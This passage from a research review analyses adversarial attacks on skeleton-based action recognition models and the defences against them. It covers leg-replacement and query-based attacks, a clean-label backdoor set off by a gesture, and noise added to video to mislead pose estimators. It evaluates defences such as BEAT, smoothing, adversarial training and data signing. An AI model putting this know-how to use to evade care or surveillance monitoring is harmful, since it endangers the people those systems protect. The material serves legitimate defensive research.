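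Large changes to the legs can also alter what the person appears to be doing. In another version of the cheering example, the feet could move by up to 0.25 per coordinate. Liu, Akhtar and Mian equate 0.02 with a twentieth of the average skeleton's height, so 0.25 would be more than half a person's height. A foot that moves that far may look like it is kicking, so the label "kicking" would not be clearly wrong. Liu, Akhtar and Mian did not show these sequences to viewers.

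### Replacing the lower body

ISAAC-N replaces part of the body outright. Cao and colleagues found that most of the joints irrelevant to the action in NTU 120 are in the lower body, so the attack works as follows:

1. Replace the lower body with one that is sitting, crouching, kneeling or half-kneeling. The attacker can record this posture personally or find one online.
2. Shift the new lower body so that it joins the upper body, and normalise the combined skeleton.
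3. If the label has not changed, run ISAAC-K's search on either the lower body or all the joints.

An attacker who stops after the second step sends no queries. Cao and colleagues tested all three versions on 500 randomly chosen 3D recordings from NTU 120. Each range in the table covers the four postures, and the average number of queries is in brackets.

| Victim model | Replacement only | Lower body also perturbed | All joints also perturbed |
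|---|---|---|---|
| MS-AAGCN | 17–18% | 77–79% (113–118) | 99% (44–46) |
| CTR-GCN | 24–28% | 89–92% (112–122) | 97% (35–36) |
| DG-STGCN | 19–23% | 86% (142–151) | 99% (56–59) |
| MS-G3D | 33–37% | 93–94% (112–134) | 99% (39–43) |
| ST-GCN | 5–7% | 34–36% (163–190) | 99% (56–59) |
| ST-GCN++ | 18–22% | 75–78% (185–218) | 98% (63–73) |

We can learn little about irrelevant joints from the last column, because ISAAC-K succeeded about as often against the same six models without replacing anything, and it took fewer queries each time.

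The middle column is more informative because the search there changes only the legs. The search fooled ST-GCN least often, but this may be because the search was weak. CIASA, which had access to gradients, fooled ST-GCN at least 60% of the time by changing any single region of the body, even though each attack had to produce a particular label.

An attacker who cannot query the model also cannot find out whether the replacement worked, or which posture works best. Changing posture repeatedly might help if different postures fool the model on different recordings. Suppose each of the four postures works on 20% of recordings. At least one would work on 59% of recordings if their successes were independent, but on only 20% if all four worked on the same recordings. Cao and colleagues do not report the overlap.

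They also tried to make models output "sit" by replacing whole regions of the body with those of someone doing that action. Replacement alone succeeded in 0% to 14% of cases. Even these successes are debatable, since a person who drinks while sitting down is doing both.

### Do the models rely too much on the legs?

Cao and colleagues conclude that models rely too heavily on parts of the body that the action does not need. This is one of several possible reasons why replacement alone changes 5% to 37% of labels.

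Some of the new labels may be reasonable, because a kick whose legs have been replaced with kneeling ones is no longer a kick. NTU 120 includes kicking, jumping up and falling down, and Cao and colleagues do not say that they left such actions out. But mistakes that the models made before the attack cannot have inflated the success rates much. ST-GCN misclassifies about 18% of NTU 120 recordings without any attack, so if those counted as successes, its success rate could not be as low as 5% to 7%.

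Joints outside the main action can also carry useful information. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Skeleton Visibility for Action Recognition*, give the example of a person who raises an arm for balance while kicking. Their recogniser uses the arm to help identify the kick. Legs may similarly help identify arm actions. A model that uses them will be more accurate on ordinary recordings but easier to mislead with a replaced body.

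For every model, the fooling rates of the four postures differ by at most four percentage points. This suggests that the cause is something all four replacements share, such as the loss of the original leg movement or a mismatch where the two bodies join. Unfamiliar postures are a less likely cause, because half-kneeling should then fool models more often than sitting, which is presumably more common in the training data.

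Tests that erase the legs help to separate these explanations. *Richly Activated Graph Convolutional Network for Robust Skeleton-based Action Recognition* reports that on NTU 120, erasing both legs cut ST-GCN's accuracy from 73.2% to 68.5% and 2s-AGCN's from 84.2% to 67.0%, equivalent to losing 6% and 20% of the correct labels. ISAAC-N's leg replacement changed a similar share for ST-GCN (5–7%) and for MS-AAGCN, a successor to 2s-AGCN (17–18%). Replacing the legs seems to harm these models about as much as erasing them, which suggests that the main problem is the loss of the original legs.

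Other models behave differently. *Action Recognition in Real-World Ambient Assisted Living Environment* (2025) gives these accuracies on NTU 60, including those of its own model, RE-TCN:

| Model | Complete skeleton | Both legs erased |
|---|---|---|
| ST-GCN | 80.7% | 77.4% |
| MS-G3D | 87.3% | 78.3% |
| CTR-GCN | 87.5% | 21.0% |
| RE-TCN | 89.8% | 89.5% |

CTR-GCN barely works when the legs are erased, but replacing them with ISAAC-N changed its label only about a quarter of the time. Erasing the joints probably does more harm by disrupting the model's calculations than by removing information. By contrast, erasing the legs made MS-G3D lose about 10% of its correct labels, while replacing them changed 33% to 37%. This is the best evidence that irrelevant legs mislead a model, although the two tests used different datasets.

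RE-TCN, which was trained with data augmentation (adding altered copies of the recordings), lost only 0.3 percentage points. This suggests that a model can recognise most NTU 60 actions without the legs, and that heavy dependence on them comes from how a model is built and trained.

Three controls would show more directly why ISAAC-N's replacement works:

| Control | What a changed label would suggest |
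|---|---|
| Put the original legs through the same shifting and normalisation | The processing causes errors |
| Use the legs of another standing person doing the same action | The mismatch between two bodies causes errors |
| Use real recordings of people doing the action while seated | The model cannot handle the posture itself |

If models failed on the real seated recordings, retraining them with more seated examples would show whether they failed because their training data lacked that posture.

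Suitable recordings already exist. *Cross-view Action Modeling, Learning and Recognition* (2014) describes MSR DailyActivity3D, a Kinect dataset of everyday activities such as drinking, eating and reading. Where possible, people perform each activity both sitting on a sofa and standing. However, *RGB-D-based Action Recognition Datasets* (2016) notes that the dataset's joint positions are very noisy because the performers are on or close to the sofa, so a model might fail on the seated recordings because of poor tracking.

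*SAFER-Activities* (Lamsal, Wickramatilake and colleagues, 2026) offers a newer option, a dataset that includes people clapping, waving, pointing, checking the time and making phone calls while seated. All five actions are also classes in NTU 60, so a model trained on NTU could be tested on them. Lamsal and colleagues merge them into a single "sit activity" class in their own experiments, so this test would need the original labels.

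### Performing the attack in front of a camera

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Adversarial Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Action Recognition*, warn that people might easily deceive a recogniser by performing actions with imperceptible perturbations. This is unlikely to work for a perturbation like ISAAC-K's. Even someone who could move their joints precisely enough would not know the perturbation in advance, because the search computes it for one particular recording, which exists only after the person has finished moving. If they repeated the action, ordinary variation between the two performances, together with tracking error, could easily be larger than the small shifts the perturbation requires.

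Liu, Akhtar and Mian came closest to testing this with CIASA. They turned 240 original skeleton sequences and their attacked versions into realistic computer-generated videos, then used a pose estimator to extract new skeletons from the videos. ST-GCN correctly classified 53.3% of the skeletons from the original sequences and 38.9% of those from the attacked ones, so the perturbation still had some effect after rendering and pose estimation.

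But no person performed these movements. The computer-generated figures followed the perturbed skeletons exactly, which a human could not do. Converting the skeletons to video and back also lowered ST-GCN's accuracy by about 35 percentage points from its usual 88.3% on this test, compared with 14 for the perturbation. The attack also no longer controlled which label ST-GCN gave. In one example, ST-GCN classified a throw as "back pain" instead of the label the attacker had chosen.

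ISAAC-N is easier to perform, since anyone who can crouch while drinking can try it. But Cao and colleagues tested it by combining skeleton data, not by filming people. A real person who crouches may also lean forward or hold their arms differently, and one leg may hide the other from the camera. These changes could make the attack succeed more or less often than the published rates.

### Training a model to respond to a gesture

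An attacker who can tamper with the training data does not need precise movements. *Towards Physical World Backdoor Attacks against Skeleton Action Recognition* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that adds an uncommon but inconspicuous movement, called the trigger, to a small number of training recordings. The trained model then gives the attacker's chosen label to any recording that contains the trigger.

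If the trigger is a particular nod and the chosen label is "waving", the attacker adds the nod to some of the waving recordings and leaves their labels unchanged. This is called a clean-label attack because anyone who checks the labels will find them correct: the people really are waving. The attack is difficult because the model can learn to recognise waving from the arm without using the nod, so Zheng, Yu and colleagues added a step that strengthens the trigger. If the attack works, the model will classify a person who nods while stealing something as waving.

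A nod varies from one performance to the next, but the model can learn to recognise it as it would any other movement. Zheng, Yu and colleagues recorded people with a Kinect v2 to imitate a physical attack, and report that it was effective. This is stronger evidence of a physical threat than CIASA's computer-generated videos, but it applies to an attacker who can plant a backdoor before training ends, whereas ISAAC-K works on a model that someone else has already trained. If the trigger is too common a movement, people will set off the backdoor by accident, and the resulting errors may lead someone to discover it.

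### Changing the video before the skeleton exists

An attacker can also alter the video from which software extracts the skeleton. Mroczek and Kepski (2026), in *A Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Human Pose Estimation and Keypoint-Based Action Recognition*, add noise to each frame so that a pose estimator puts the joints in the wrong places. They measure the effect with object keypoint similarity (OKS), which compares the estimated poses before and after the change:

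OKS = (1/M) Σ_i exp(−d_i² / (2s²κ_i²))

Here M is the number of visible joints, d_i is the distance between the two estimates of joint i, s is the person's size in the image, and κ_i sets the error tolerance for that joint. The score is 1 for identical poses and approaches 0 as they move apart.

Like BASAR, the attack builds on the Boundary Attack. It starts with strong random noise, tries 30 variations of equal strength, and keeps the one that gives the lowest similarity. It then makes a small adjustment and repeats the process 15 times. The final noise becomes the starting point for the next frame, which keeps the changes consistent over time. Similarity to the pose in the previous clean frame also has a 10% weight in the score.

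Mroczek and Kepski call this a decision-based black-box attack, but the attacker sees the estimated position of every joint. This is far more informative than the single label available to ISAAC-K, because the attacker can measure how much the pose has changed after each query. The attack still takes up to 902 queries per frame, so a 64-frame clip could require almost 58,000, whereas ISAAC-K usually needs a few dozen for a whole recording.

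They tested four pose estimators on part of Penn Action, a collection of sports videos. A separate recogniser, PoseC3D, then classified the resulting poses. The table compares its accuracy under attack with its accuracy under random noise of the same strength.

| Pose estimator | Original video | Random noise | Attack | Fall in OKS under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.0% | 78.1% | 72.9% | 0.132 |
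| MobileNetV2 | 73.5% | 72.4% | 66.3% | 0.149 |
| YOLO-Pose M | 76.8% | 72.5% | 69.9% | 0.080 |
| YOLO-Pose S | 71.7% | 65.3% | 57.9% | 0.115 |

The attack lowered accuracy by 6 to 14 percentage points, whereas ISAAC-K causes near-total failure. One reason is that the attack tries only to distort the pose and never queries the action recogniser, and a distorted golf swing may still look like a golf swing. With the two YOLO-Pose models, random noise alone accounted for roughly half or more of the lost accuracy. PoseC3D was not trained on Penn Action, so the results might differ for a recogniser built for these videos.

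Part of the effect comes from hiding the person rather than moving their joints. ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2 rely on a separate detector to find the person first. Under attack, missed detections rose from an average of 4.9 to 16.3 per video for ResNet-50 and from 8.6 to 21.6 for MobileNetV2. When Mroczek and Kepski gave ResNet-50 the person's location from the clean video, OKS fell by 0.054 instead of 0.132. A monitoring system could notice a skeleton that keeps disappearing more easily than one with a slightly misplaced elbow.

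The noise may be visible. Mroczek and Kepski report a signal-to-noise ratio of about 30 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error per pixel of about 8 brightness levels out of 255. Structural similarity, a measure that equals 1 for identical images, was only about 0.7. They describe the changes as visually limited but did not test them on viewers.

This attack also requires access to the video between the camera and the pose estimator. In the system Cao and colleagues describe, the attacker would have to break into the local device, because only the skeleton goes to the cloud. Someone in front of the camera could not add the noise by moving differently. They would need something like a printed pattern that disrupts the pose estimator. Mroczek and Kepski leave physical attacks to future work.

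## Defences and how they fare

A defence can make the recogniser harder to fool or check the data and queries that reach it. Cao and colleagues tested only the first kind. Two of these defences barely affected ISAAC-K. Training the recogniser on examples produced by the attack helped a little, but ISAAC-K still succeeded nine times out of ten.

### BEAT

Adversarial training usually means retraining the whole model. Wang, Diao and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Black-box Skeleton-based Human Activity Classifiers*, proposed a cheaper form called BEAT (Bayesian Energy-based Adversarial Training), which leaves the trained recogniser as it is. BEAT adds a small two-layer network f after the recogniser g and sums their outputs:

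scores(x) = g(x) + f(g(x))

BEAT trains five versions of f and averages their predictions, so an attacker has to fool the average. This step is Bayesian because it samples several of the many networks that could fit the training data instead of relying on one.

BEAT also samples its training examples instead of taking them from one particular attack. The probability of choosing a perturbed sequence x̃ is proportional to

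exp( g(x̃)[y] − λ · d(x, x̃) )

Here g(x̃)[y] is the score of the correct label, λ is a weight, and d measures how far x̃ differs from the original in bone lengths, positions, velocities and accelerations, so the examples stay close to the original movement.

BEAT worked well against white-box attacks. On NTU 60, SMART with 1,000 steps fooled four undefended models almost every time, but only 32% to 73% of the time after BEAT. Accuracy on unaltered recordings changed by less than one percentage point across all the datasets.

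BEAT hardly affected ISAAC-K. Cao and colleagues applied BEAT to six graph networks on three-dimensional NTU 60 and NTU 120 skeletons, and the attack still succeeded 97% to 100% of the time. The average number of queries rose noticeably in only one of the 12 tests, from 43 to 91 for DG-STGCN on NTU 120. Cao and colleagues suggest that BEAT's training examples differ too much from ISAAC-K's adversarial examples in constraints and sparsity. The size of the perturbations probably matters too, since the distance term makes large ones rare in training.

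Another likely reason is that part of BEAT's protection works only against attackers who use the defended model's gradients. Wang and colleagues found that the averaged gradient shrinks towards zero as BEAT adds more networks. SMART fooled SGN 96% of the time with one added network, 40% with five and 27% with seven. They checked for this problem with a version of SMART that averages gradients over several similar inputs, and its success rate was at most 3.5 points higher. But that version still needs gradients, and ISAAC-K doesn't.

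Transfer-based attacks are a better check because they use gradients from a surrogate model. Diao and colleagues tested TASAR against BEAT and TRADES, an adversarial training method that also penalises a model for giving different outputs for a recording and its perturbed copy. The table shows TASAR's success rates on NTU 60 with a distance limit of 0.01.

| Surrogate | Victim model | No defence | BEAT | TRADES |
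|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-GCN | MS-G3D | 65% | 52% | 10% |
| ST-GCN | CTR-GCN | 20% | 20% | 13% |
| MS-G3D | ST-GCN | 49% | 41% | 20% |
| MS-G3D | CTR-GCN | 41% | 32% | 18% |

BEAT helped only slightly here, even though the perturbations were small. TRADES did much better, although in Wang and colleagues' tests it had failed completely against SMART and lowered accuracy on unaltered NTU 60 recordings by three to five percentage points. The main comparisons in this literature don't test ISAAC-K against TRADES, which would be more informative than testing it against BEAT.

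Cao and colleagues conclude that BEAT weakens BASAR but not ISAAC-K, although the two attacks were evaluated with different measures. Wang and colleagues report only how much BASAR distorts the skeleton, not how often it succeeds. On NTU 60, BEAT raised BASAR's average joint displacement from 0.03 to 0.05 for ST-GCN and left it unchanged for MS-G3D. Cao and colleagues report ISAAC-K's success rate and queries after BEAT, but not its distortion. BEAT may also force ISAAC-K to make larger changes within the limit of 0.4.

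### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to the input many times and combines the model's answers. A small adversarial change should then matter less, because the noise drowns it out. The version in *Towards Understanding the Adversarial Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Action Recognition* has four steps:

1. Make 50 copies of the recording and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each.
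2. Smooth each copy over time with a filter five or seven frames wide.
3. Run the recogniser on every copy.
4. Add up the scores and choose the label with the highest total.

A white-box attack that had fooled the undefended models every time left them with 40% to 62% accuracy when they used this defence.

Smoothing can also come with a guarantee. If the correct label wins on at least a share p_A of the noisy copies, and no other label wins on more than p_B, the answer cannot change as long as the perturbation's l2 norm is below

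R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, with σ = 0.1, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is about 0.13. More noise extends the guarantee but makes the action harder to recognise. HCN, a convolutional network, kept about 50% guaranteed accuracy at a radius of 0.5, but its accuracy on unaltered recordings fell by 10 to 20 points.

The l2 norm combines the changes to every coordinate, so a radius of 0.5 is not necessarily a looser limit than ISAAC-K's 0.4. The next table shows how far each coordinate can move within that radius if all move equally through 64 frames.

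| Joints moved | Coordinates moved | Largest shift covered by the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 192 | 0.036 |
| 18 | 3,456 | 0.0085 |
| 25 | 4,800 | 0.0072 |

If the scales match, ISAAC-K may move each coordinate 47 times as far as the guarantee covers when 18 joints move. The guarantee covers larger shifts when fewer joints move, so it would be more useful against a very sparse attack.

In Cao and colleagues' tests, smoothing stopped between 0% and 7% of ISAAC-K's attacks. They counted an attack as stopped only if the perturbation fell within the guaranteed radius. A smoothed model can still give the correct label outside that radius, so these figures may understate the defence. Cao and colleagues partly attribute the low figures to skeleton models being less sensitive to small perturbations than image models. This is puzzling because lower sensitivity should make a guarantee easier to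 obtain.

Smoothing still seems likely to do poorly against ISAAC-K. The attack probably shifts joints the same way for long stretches, and a filter seven frames wide leaves such a shift almost unchanged. Averaging over random noise doesn't remove it either. Smoothing has also done poorly against other strong attacks. In Wang and colleagues' tests on NTU 60, SMART fooled smoothed models every time. Lu and colleagues found that adding more noise in training made MS-G3D harder to fool on HDM05, but their no-box attack makes much smaller changes.

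### Training on the attack's own examples

Cao and colleagues also trained four ST-GCN++ models, each on examples resembling one version of their attacks. At each stage of training, they searched for a perturbation that increased the model's error, then adjusted the model to reduce that error. They searched using five steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the gradient and brings the result back within the allowed limits after each step. For the three versions of ISAAC-N, which replaces the legs, they used only the sitting posture.

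| Attack | Success before | Success after | Queries before | Queries after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISAAC-K | 98% | 90% | 30 | 38 |
| ISAAC-N, replacement only | 18% | 12% | 0 | 0 |
| ISAAC-N, legs also perturbed | 76% | 65% | 201 | 237 |
| ISAAC-N, all joints also perturbed | 98% | 86% | 63 | 79 |

The second row is the most surprising. Replacing the legs still fooled that model 12% of the time, even though it had trained on correctly labelled recordings with seated legs, which can be made without gradient steps. Some of these actions may be hard to recognise without the original legs, however the model is trained.

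Cao and colleagues think the training examples were too weak. Five steps usually bring an image close to the decision boundary, but they argue that a skeleton needs many more because it is low-dimensional and its bones and movement are constrained. If they are right, the model was trained on examples that were never close to fooling it.

Researchers could test whether weak training examples explain ISAAC-K's success by increasing the number of steps and recording what share of the examples fool the model. If ISAAC-K still succeeded 90% of the time against a model trained on examples that usually fooled it, weak examples could not fully explain the result. Researchers could also train directly on ISAAC-K's output, though generating it for every recording would take far more computation.

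Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the number of steps isn't the only problem. The rival defences they tested were trained on 20-step examples with a distance limit of 0.005, and SMART still fooled them almost every time on NTU 60. When they raised the limit for TRADES to as much as 0.05, it resisted SMART better but lost accuracy on unaltered recordings. Cao and colleagues don't report their retrained models' accuracy on unaltered recordings, so it is unknown whether the improvement in the table came with a similar loss.

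Another option is to train a network to generate the adversarial examples. *Attack Assessment and Augmented Identity Recognition for Human Skeleton Data* (Zalameda, Witherow and colleagues, 2023) does this for a model that identifies nine people by their walk. It reports better resistance to five attacks that the model had not trained on, with no loss of accuracy on real data. Identifying people from three-frame clips of their walk is a much narrower task than recognising actions.

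Cao and colleagues also derive a limit on how much worse a trained model can do on new attacked recordings than on those in its training set. One part of this limit shrinks as the training set grows, and increases with the square root of the number of coordinates the attack changes in a recording. Other things being equal, changing a quarter as many coordinates halves that part, while going from 25 joints to 18 reduces it by only 15%. Resistance to a sparse attack should therefore carry over to new recordings more easily, but training includes fewer changes to other joints.

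This is only an upper limit on the gap. The model may still be vulnerable to the attack, even on its training recordings. The limit also doesn't predict the order of the results, since success fell most for the version that perturbs every joint.

### What frequency analysis adds

Defences can work better when the attack is smaller. Tanaka, Kera and Kawamoto (2023), in *Fourier Analysis on Robustness of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained two graph networks on PGD examples from NTU 60. The training is conventional, and the Fourier analysis is used to explain its effects, although Cao and colleagues describe this as a Fourier-based training method.

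The perturbation's l2 norm could be at most three times the length of the person's head. The table gives results for networks that use joint positions. Accuracy under attack was measured only on recordings that both versions of a network had classified correctly.

| Model | Training | Unaltered recordings | Under PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-GCN | Standard | 85.3% | 6.0% |
| ST-GCN | Adversarial | 79.8% | 61.2% |
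| TCA-GCN | Standard | 89.4% | 1.7% |
| TCA-GCN | Adversarial | 82.1% | 64.6% |

If a head is 20 centimetres long, this limit lets each of 3,456 coordinates move by about one centimetre. If ISAAC-K's unit is the metre, that is a fortieth of ISAAC-K's limit.

The Fourier analysis splits a perturbation into slow and fast changes over time, and into smooth and uneven patterns across the body. Tanaka and colleagues found that standard models were most sensitive to slow changes. Adversarial training helped most against fast ones, and successful attacks on the retrained models consisted mainly of low frequencies. ISAAC-K's long, steady shifts are slow changes, so the attack may exploit the kind of perturbation against which this training helps least, though Tanaka and colleagues did not test ISAAC-K.

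Adversarial training could also make a model more vulnerable to leg replacement. When Tanaka and colleagues set the coordinates of both legs to zero, ST-GCN's accuracy was 95.5% with standard training and 87.5% with adversarial training, and TCA-GCN's was 90.4% and 72.8%. These results are for networks that used joint positions. Some networks that used bones or motion did better after adversarial training.

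### Rounding the coordinates

In *QCLR* (October 2026), Nanzhu Chen and colleagues found that BEAT and TRADES offered little protection to recognisers that learn from unlabelled recordings. Their defence for these recognisers rounds each input coordinate to the nearest 0.1 to remove small changes. Inside the network, it also replaces spatial and temporal features with the nearest entries in learned lists. They report much better resistance to white-box and black-box attacks, with accuracy close to that of the original models.

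Rounding works best when the perturbation is much smaller than the rounding step. With a step of 0.1, rounding removes a change from 0.52 to 0.54, because both values become 0.5, but it enlarges a change from 0.54 to 0.56, because the rounded value moves from 0.5 to 0.6. If coordinates are spread evenly, a shift of 0.01 alters about one rounded value in ten. A shift of 0.4, ISAAC-K's limit, is exactly four steps, so rounding does not reduce it.

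Rounding also blocks ordinary gradients, which should hinder a white-box attacker more than it hinders ISAAC-K. Coarser rounding would remove larger perturbations but also erase more of the real movement.

### Checks outside the model

ISAAC-K needs to send trial sequences, read the labels and replace the real recording, and a provider could interfere with each step. Apart from capping the attack at 2,000 queries, Cao and colleagues report no tests of the checks below, so the case for these checks rests on how the attack works.

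A query limit would have to be very low to stop an attack that needs only a few dozen queries. A system that sends a clip every two seconds makes 30 queries a minute and 43,200 a day in normal use, so a daily limit would be almost useless against such an attack. An alarm that goes off when an expected clip does not arrive might be more effective, since the attacker has to hold back the real recording during the search.

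**Near-duplicate detection.** A provider could compare each new sequence with recent ones and flag clusters of near-copies. ISAAC-K's trial sequences all come from one recording, and during a binary search they differ only in the size of the perturbation. Real recordings of someone repeating an action vary much more. An attacker might respond by spreading queries over several accounts or mixing in unrelated recordings, but either would slow the attack.

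*Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes a defence for classifiers in general. When every label has a low score, a sign that the input is near the decision boundary, the defence adds noise to the model's answer. This could mislead ISAAC-K's binary search. But an attacker with a limit of 0.4 does not need to locate the boundary precisely and could test each direction at the full distance, where the model may be confident in a wrong label. The defence would also add noise to the answers for real recordings on which every label scores low, which is a serious drawback if one of them shows a fall.

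**Bone lengths.** ISAAC-K lets each bone's length change by up to 10% in any frame. Checking bone lengths in single frames would cause many false alarms, because a Kinect's normal error of 2.5 centimetres is 10% of a 25-centimetre forearm. Averaging over consecutive frames would reduce random error but not a steady distortion. A care system could look for steady distortion by comparing the average with the resident's usual measurements. An attacker could avoid this check by keeping bone lengths unchanged, as BASAR tries to do, though ISAAC-K might then need more queries or fail more often.

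**Smoothness.** When ISAAC-K reverses the direction of some joints partway through a recording, those joints jump. A smoothness check could flag such jumps, but tracking errors cause them too. The check would also miss any attack that succeeds with the starting direction, which involves no reversals.

**Authenticated data.** The device that extracts the skeleton could sign each recording with a secret key, and the recogniser could reject anything without a valid signature. The recogniser would then detect a change to even a single coordinate, provided that it checks the signature after the last point where an attacker could alter the data. Including the time in the signed data would also stop an attacker from substituting an old recording. Signing offers no protection if the attacker controls the device or alters the video before the skeleton is extracted. A person who crouches while drinking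 to confuse the recogniser would also pass, because the recording is genuine.
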